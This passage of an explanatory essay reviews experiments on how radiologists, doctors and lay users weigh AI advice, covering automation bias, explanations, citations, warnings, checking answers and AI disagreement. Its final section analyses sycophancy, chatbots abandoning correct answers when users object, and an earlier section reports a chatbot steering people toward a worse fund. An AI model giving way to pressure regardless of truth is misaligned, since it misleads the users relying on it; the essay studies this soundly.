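A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has more time to judge a computer's advice than a pilot whose aircraft is stalling, and years of training to help her do it. That training can also make her doubt the advice, because an expert who disagrees with an AI has some reason to think the AI is wrong. The results of two experiments from 2023, both now dated, seem to conflict. Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight in one, while wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the other.

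### A good AI that did not raise accuracy

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first appeared in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. For each patient, radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and judged whether these needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

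Most radiologists read different patients in each condition. But 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These two groups showed how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five chest specialists. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel that could be wrong.

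The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Reading with the AI took about 4% longer, or roughly seven seconds on an average reading of 2.8 minutes.

The average combined benefits and harms. The AI helped radiologists when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, but hindered them when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped those who would have been unsure on their own, and hindered those who would have been confident that an abnormality was absent.

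The radiologists seem to have thought well of the AI but relied mainly on their own reading. Before they started, they had read about the AI's record and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said in a survey afterwards that it was inaccurate, so open distrust does not explain these results.

### How radiologists weighed the AI's evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. The comparison uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader multiplies her own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times likelier the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The researchers estimated two weights that allow for departures from this ideal:

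log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely, and the AI then provides new evidence that is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. She should raise her estimate to 71%, but with these weights she would raise it only to 35%.

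In this model, giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist worse than she was alone, because she still gets part of the benefit. The harm came because radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose the AI gives a 40% probability for a disease that few patients have. If the radiologist has already noticed the shadow that led to this figure, she counts the shadow twice when she raises her estimate because 40% is high for a rare disease. If the shadow looked much worse to her than 40% suggests, the AI's figure may even be a reason to lower her estimate.

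Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what this mistake would do to them, then measured how the AI actually changed their average error, in percentage points of probability:

| Expected effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Estimate moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
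| Estimate moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA similarly argues that wherever AI is consistently better than doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors using AI. But 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. In later analyses cited by Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more.

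### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

The last column of this table combines the published averages, given that 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct:

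| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with incorrect suggestions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. They also accepted slightly more of the correct suggestions, so their expertise seems to have helped them tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Even so, they scored barely above the 70% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion, and the other two groups scored below it.

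All the radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without them. The mammograms with incorrect suggestions may also have been harder to read, which could explain some of the gap between correct and incorrect suggestions. The protection that experience gave may not extend to other kinds of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an aviation study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not pointed out.

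That kind of error matters in mammography, where an AI may fail to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. Readers also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. This fits the earlier prediction that trust makes people watch less. However, eye movements show only where readers looked, so they are not a full test of situational awareness.

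Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow a system without checking contrary evidence from people who have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. The shorter looks suggest that the mammogram readers failed to check at least some of the time. A radiologist who studies a suspicious area and still accepts the AI's all-clear has already seen the evidence, so getting her to look longer would not help.

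### How experts can underuse good advice and still follow bad advice

The accuracy formula from the opening section shows how both findings can be true:

accuracy = r·c + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The same user can reject correct advice and also be misled by incorrect advice. The very experienced mammogram readers disagreed with 18% of the correct suggestions, but were also wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

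Suppose a radiologist decides whether a disease is present and is right 75% of the time alone, whether or not the AI is right. The AI is right 85% of the time. With its advice, she is right in 80% of the cases where it is right and 47% of the cases where it is wrong, so

accuracy = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 0.75

The radiologist's overall accuracy has not changed, because it rose by five percentage points in the majority of cases, where the AI was right, and fell by 28 points in the rest, where it was wrong. A researcher who looked at her average would say that she ignores a more accurate AI, since she still rejects a fifth of its correct advice, while one who looked only at the AI's errors would say that she trusts it too much.

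The two experiments also used different standards. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal reader, while Dratsch and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers after right and wrong AI suggestions. Even an ideal reader does worse when the AI is wrong, because deferring to a more accurate AI means repeating some of its mistakes. The drop that Dratsch and colleagues found therefore does not by itself prove that the radiologists trusted the AI too much, especially as its first ten suggestions had all been right.

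### Radiologists using a language model

Newer experiments have tested how doctors use advice from large language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the advice.

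| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Correct diagnoses followed | Incorrect diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. "Followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which she may have reached independently.

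Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. This is true compared with the ranked list, which may have made other diagnoses harder to think of. But radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw little or no explanation. They outscored that group because they received more accurate advice and followed more of it when it was correct. The reasoning made no significant difference in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although it still helped in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

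The radiologists also had trouble replacing the wrong diagnoses they rejected. The group given step-by-step reasoning rejected 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses but found the right answer in at most 37% of those cases. This limit follows from the group's overall score. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below 80%, and at least 73 percentage points of that score came from following GPT-4's correct diagnoses.

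### Citations that made wrong answers convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that cites medical texts to support its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the assistant's choice and its sources, judged whether each source supported that choice, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question.

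When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the assistant was right, she adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When she was right and the assistant was wrong, she kept her own answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on what she thought of the citations:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Wrong first answer changed to the assistant's correct one | Right first answer abandoned when the assistant was wrong |
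|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the assistant | 76.9% | 65.2% |
| None supported the assistant | 34.0% | 8.0% |

Doctors who doubted the citations were well protected from the assistant's errors, but they also rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that would have fixed their own mistakes. Their doubt was partly justified, because the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the citations found at least one supportive, and on 66% of the others. But 66% is well above half, so missing support was a weak reason to reject an answer outright.

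The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. A doctor may have judged a citation more favourably because she already found the answer convincing. The researchers hid the names of the sources, so a well-known textbook's reputation could not have influenced the doctors as it might in practice.

### Whether training and warnings help

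*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

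Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18 points less often. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors reduced accuracy only in the other three cases, first-choice accuracy in those cases was about 37 points lower. The course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

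A warning about the particular case seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

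The traffic light could help doctors tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones because it showed which ones to doubt. But the doctors received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The planted errors may also have made the warning seem more effective than it would be in practice. Three other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted, but they may share ChatGPT's natural mistakes and give those a green light.

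Other proposed safeguards have a mixed record. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the chest X-ray AI did show probabilities, and radiologists became less accurate when the probabilities were mid-range. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

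### The time a second opinion takes

An AI's opinion saves a doctor time only if it lets her skip some of her own work. If she still reads the whole X-ray and then considers the AI's answer, the advice adds work, as it did for the radiologists who took 4% longer.

Language models have not consistently saved time either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds per case and the others 565, but the difference was not significant. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treating and managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*.

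### Whether real practice would look different

Several of these experiments exaggerate the total harm because their suggestions were wrong far more often than a good medical AI's would be. About a third of the mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half the recommendations in the trials with planted errors. Among the very experienced mammogram readers, accuracy was 37 percentage points lower after a wrong suggestion than after a right one. A gap of that size lowers overall accuracy by 11 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by less than one point if 2.3% are.

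The second figure comes from a trial of a real system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, used an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after the AI's advice in 32 readings, or 0.6%. Twelve of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or about one for every ten wrong predictions.

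Experiments in which the AI errs often could also understate how often doctors accept any one error, because doctors may stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. Some users of the more reliable vehicle aid seem to have done this. The pathology trial is somewhat reassuring, but its pathologists knew they were in a study.

CheXpert made its own mistakes in the chest X-ray experiment, so the objection about error rates does not apply there. Radiologists did better with the patient's history, but having it did not significantly change the effect of the AI, so missing clinical context does not explain the result either. They were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

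Context may matter more in the language-model experiments. Spitzer and colleagues' descriptions averaged 55 words, and Chanda and colleagues told doctors not to consult colleagues or textbooks. A doctor in a clinic could examine the patient again or order another test, which would help her reject bad advice without rejecting as much good advice. But she would have to suspect an error first, and each check would take time from other patients.

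## Chatbots: people who say they distrust the advice and still take it

A doctor who doubts a language model can fall back on her training, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about money, health or facts usually have less to check its answers against. Many of them also say they distrust AI. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who prefer to ask a human are less influenced by AI advice. Across three experiments with more than 1,250 people, AI advice changed investment decisions about as much as human advice did.

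### Investing on the advice of a human or an AI

Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then studied some investments and made a provisional decision. A human or an AI, chosen at random, gave them a recommendation, and they could then change the amount they invested. Participants won or lost real money on the investments.

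The usual measure of influence in such experiments is the weight of advice, which shows how far a person moves from her first decision towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount)

The weight given to advice is 0 if someone ignores it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If an investor first plans to invest £40, the adviser recommends £80 and she settles on £57, the weight is 17/40, or about 0.43. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster about two experiments, also reports an average weight of about 0.43. These were probably the first two of the three experiments. In one, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the other, 578 people made 26 each. In both, people gave similar weight to human and AI advice.

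A weight near 0.5 would be sensible if the adviser and the participant were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, because averaging their judgements would cancel some of the errors. But Musso and Kappes did not study how accurate or profitable the AI's recommendations were. Their results show that people with misgivings about AI still follow its advice, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

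The misgivings were also mild. In the first experiment on the poster, the average preference was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). People with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred, and *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports the same pattern across all 716 participants in the two experiments. The finding that stated preferences hardly matter therefore applies best to people whose preferences are weak.

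### What people mean when they say they distrust AI

One of the three experiments also measured trust. According to Antipov, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced others. Trust and compliance were also only loosely related in many older automation experiments, as the ship-steering research showed.

Random assignment may partly explain the result, because it removed the choice of whether to ask a chatbot for advice, which distrust is most likely to affect. Participants who distrusted chatbots might never have asked one for investment advice, but they received it anyway, and it influenced them as much as it influenced the others. Distrust may therefore keep people from consulting a chatbot without protecting them from advice they did not request, such as an AI summary above search results.

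Musso and Kappes suggest that people may also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. A person can worry about what AI will do to jobs and still expect it to compare two investments correctly. Devlin and Stilgoe's report on British attitudes, *AI*, found that members of Generation Z were more likely to use AI regularly, but also thought it brought more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use. These attitudes are compatible if the doubts are about AI's effects rather than its answers.

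People can also rate an adviser highly without its advice measurably changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the three groups, so neither kind of adviser had a measurable effect.

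Other research has found that attitudes do matter. The American Marketing Association's summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes research by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School in which people with high trust in AI were more vulnerable to its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, using questions with correct answers that people could stop and work out for themselves, whereas investors can't look up next month's returns. Trust may matter mainly by affecting whether people check the advice, which would explain why it made so little difference in the investment game.

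### A chatbot with a reason to mislead

Doubt could also come from knowing that an adviser gains if people follow its advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was better whatever happened. Participants could have found the better fund without help, and most of those without a chatbot did.

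A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 3,700 participants and a drop from 64% to 34%.

With these figures, the good chatbot corrected at least 20 of the 36 people in every 100 who would have chosen badly, or more than half. The bad chatbot misled about 30 of the 64 who would have chosen well, or nearly half. People were therefore only slightly better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice. If a chatbot promoted the better fund 60% of the time, people would choose about as well as they would without it.

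The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. People with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed participants, but significantly less than the chatbot did. In the investment game, human and AI advice had similar weight, perhaps because the AI only recommended an amount and couldn't argue its case.

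The disclosure gave people a good reason to compare the funds but no information about which was better. They may not have believed that the bank's interest affected the chatbot, or they may have believed it and still found the argument convincing.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who doubt both a chatbot and themselves can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether people still decline when an AI can supply an answer, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

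The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would have to guess. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. The experiments show what people do with a chatbot that is wrong, but they are little evidence of how accurate chatbots are, because stronger models often got five of the six questions right.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time people without AI declined 44% and those with it declined 3%, the largest gap in the series. In the other three experiments, people without AI declined 17% to 35% of the questions when no money was at stake, and those with AI declined 1% or 2%.

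Access to the AI also made people less accurate. Without incentives, they answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Many must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they already had the right one or would have reached it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, however, people were more confident with the AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

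This is unusually high compliance. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. But participants in the Marcoccia study often had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestion, for example when they had no idea what colour a turtle was.

The drop in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. If a chatbot had usually answered their questions about films correctly in the past, it was reasonable to expect the same here. Participants also lost nothing by copying its answer when mistakes were not penalized. The loss of correct answers is better evidence of misuse, because participants who would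 have answered correctly on their own had some knowledge to weigh against the AI's claim.

### What paying for accuracy changed

In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second of the three, a reminder of the rule accompanied every question:

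| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no incentive | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No AI, incentive | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, no incentive | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| AI available, incentive | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Without the AI, the incentive improved people's judgement about when to answer. The share of questions they declined rose by nine percentage points, but they gave about as many right answers as before, so nearly all the answers they withheld would have been wrong. With the AI available, the incentive reduced the share of wrong answers by 11 points, with about half replaced by right answers and half by "I don't know". People also asked the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

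But the AI lowered the share of questions people declined by about as much when money was at stake as when it was not. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of the incentive on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this. By the averages in the table, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and those without it about three cents, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

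Confidence may explain why. In the experiment that measured it, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100 when money was at stake, not significantly lower than without money at stake. Someone who is 74% sure should answer under this rule. The incentive gave people a reason to act on their doubts, but the AI had left them with few.

The results were similar in the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. People with the AI declined 1% of questions without an incentive and 7% with one, compared with 35% and 39% for people without the AI. People therefore commit to the advice even when they did not decide to ask for it.

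Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, so none of this shows that people trusted the AI. The researchers suggest that seeing an answer on the screen may make it feel easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may keep people from noticing their own uncertainty. In either case, a person could say that she distrusts chatbots and still copy a chatbot's answer.

### Warnings that raise doubt without changing decisions

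*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots provided by companies, hospitals and other organisations, including what people do when such a chatbot gives plausible but false information. The paper separates three steps that other researchers often combine: suspecting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to follow it. A user can suspect an answer and still follow it without checking, or check it and miss the error.

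Most of the evidence concerns only the last step. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, two examine suspicion and six examine checking. When a warning has no effect in the other studies, it is hard to know whether people never became suspicious or became suspicious and did nothing.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not see the notice. In another study, messages about the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by an AI.

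People may also overlook a notice. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which labelling a short text about nutrition as AI-written barely affected how people rated it, but only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source.

Information about where a system tends to fail seems more useful. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, this information helped people catch errors and use advice more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citations and visible inconsistencies also tended to reduce compliance with wrong answers. Explanations alone increased compliance with both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues reason that a citation makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

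A warning may not protect the organisation either. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A sceptical customer could have found the mistake by looking further on the site, but would first have needed a reason to suspect that particular answer.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

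In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which websites people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Each of the 199 participants saw six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen, and it was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could also use any other source.

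Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and not on the properties of the answer. Some people always checked, while others never did. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot.

This doubt was general, but it could still help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as it did for the chemical-plant students who could check their alarms. Someone who reliably checks a random half of a chatbot's answers will reject only wrong ones, but she will miss about half of the wrong answers and spend time checking right ones.

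People who checked the advice with another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who checked it with an ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on medical questions in which searching the web reduced blind agreement with an AI and made people more accurate, though they still did worse than people who had no AI.

Checking also takes time, and people use chatbots partly to save time. In another experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, people judged whether claims were true faster with ChatGPT than by reading Wikipedia, and about as accurately overall, but they were less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Someone who then checked the answer on Wikipedia would lose much of the time saved.

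Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants were given a chatbot with a warm, friendly style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more than those given a neutral one. A friendly style is a poor reason to doubt a chatbot less, because it doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

### When two AIs disagree

A second AI can give people a reason to doubt the first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trivia tournament. The 23 players, in nine teams, were experienced competitors who knew far more than ordinary chatbot users. For each game, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of up to 16. On one type of question, the humans agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, explanation and confidence figure, and then gave a final answer.

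The humans' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's 59%, but the teams' final answers after collaborating were right 82% of the time. Teams switched to the AIs' answer in 82% of cases when both AIs gave the same correct one, but switched in only 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one AI was right.

Disagreement between AIs is a good reason for doubt. Suppose two AIs are each right 60% of the time, independently, and give the same wrong answer in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong. They are both right on 36% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, each is right only 40% of the time. A team that is right 43% of the time on its own has little reason to switch to either answer, unless it can tell which AI is more reliable on the subject.

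The two AIs may make the same mistakes. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams with a right answer abandoned it in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. If both AIs in the example were wrong and chose the same wrong answer three quarters of the time, the answer they agreed on would be right only 75% of the time. A user who asks two chatbots can't easily tell how independent they are.

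An AI that supported the humans' mistake did more harm. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but siding with two votes against one is often sensible, and the figure includes only cases in which the majority was wrong. The same habit would also have helped teams keep a right answer when one AI wrongly disagreed.

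The confidence figures were little help because they came from different developers' AIs and were not comparable. When teams chose an answer because of its confidence figure, they were right only 52% of the time. Experience helped more. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later in the tournament. The teams could see which AIs had been right in earlier rounds. Most people who ask a chatbot about health or money seldom find out whether it was right.

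Teams could also silence an AI on questions where the first player to respond answers for the team. One AI responded early with "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to silence it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AIs than they would have otherwise. The silenced AIs still made suggestions on the other type of question, so a team could distrust an AI's judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge.

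### When the AI disagrees with the user

People who reject an AI's advice may become less confident in their own judgement. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment in which 440 people made a judgement and then saw a recommendation that contradicted it. Their confidence fell when the recommendation supposedly came from an AI, and fell more among those who rejected the advice.

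This is roughly what good reasoning would produce, though it could look like harm to people who were right to stand firm. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is 80% sure of hers, and an AI that is right 75% of the time chooses the other. If their errors are unrelated, her odds of being right fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57%. She should keep her answer but be much less sure of it. Someone who was only 60% sure should switch, and can then be 67% sure of the new answer, which is more confident than she was before the advice.

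The people who rejected the advice were also probably more confident to begin with, so their confidence had more room to drop. Because participants chose whether to accept the advice, the comparison can't show that rejecting it caused the larger drop.

In the film experiments, by contrast, people who had the AI were far more confident than those who did not. The order of events may explain the difference. The 440 participants had committed to an answer before the AI contradicted them, whereas someone who asks an AI straight away may never form their own view. If so, people who decide first would doubt wrong advice more, but they would also doubt their own right answers more.

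### Telling the chatbot it is wrong

In most of these experiments, a participant's doubt could not change the advice. Four of the five film experiments, for example, used recorded answers. In an ordinary conversation, a user can tell the chatbot she thinks it is wrong, and it may then apologise and give a different answer, even if the first was correct.

A chatbot can give way when a user objects because it generates each reply from the whole conversation, including the objection. Users are often right when they correct a chatbot, so an objection is some evidence of a mistake. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement, so training can reward giving way whether or not the user is right, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheung's participants judged chatbots more sycophantic than human advisers but also more trustworthy.

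Whether objecting improves the advice depends on both sides of the conversation. Suppose the chatbot's first answers have reliability r. The user challenges a share q of the correct ones and a share Q of the incorrect ones. When challenged, the chatbot abandons a share g of its correct answers and corrects a share G of its incorrect ones. If she accepts whatever it ends up with, objecting raises her accuracy only when

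(Q/q) × (G/g) > r/(1 − r)

The user's discrimination is the rate at which they challenge wrong answers divided by the rate at which they challenge right ones. The chatbot's discrimination is the rate at which it corrects challenged wrong answers divided by the rate at which it abandons challenged right ones. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, challenges improve accuracy only when the product of these two ratios exceeds nine. Suppose the user challenges half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, and the chatbot corrects 60% of the challenged wrong answers and abandons 20% of the challenged right ones. The product is 15, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%. If the chatbot instead gives way to 60% of the same challenges whether it was right or wrong, the product is five and accuracy falls to 87.6%.

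When a chatbot backs down, the user may also take this as proof that she was right. Suppose that, when she objects, she thinks its answer is 70% likely to be correct. If the chatbot abandons 10% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones when challenged, her estimate should fall to 28% when it backs down. If it abandons 50% of correct answers, her estimate should fall only to 66%, because it backs down almost as often when it is correct as when it is incorrect. If she then treats its change of answer as a second opinion, she counts her own doubt twice.

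She can avoid this by asking the question again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion, or by asking another chatbot. The new answer won't depend on her objection, but it may contain the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues' finding that people who consulted a second AI were more accurate is consistent with this advice, but those people chose to consult it and may have been more accurate because they were more careful.
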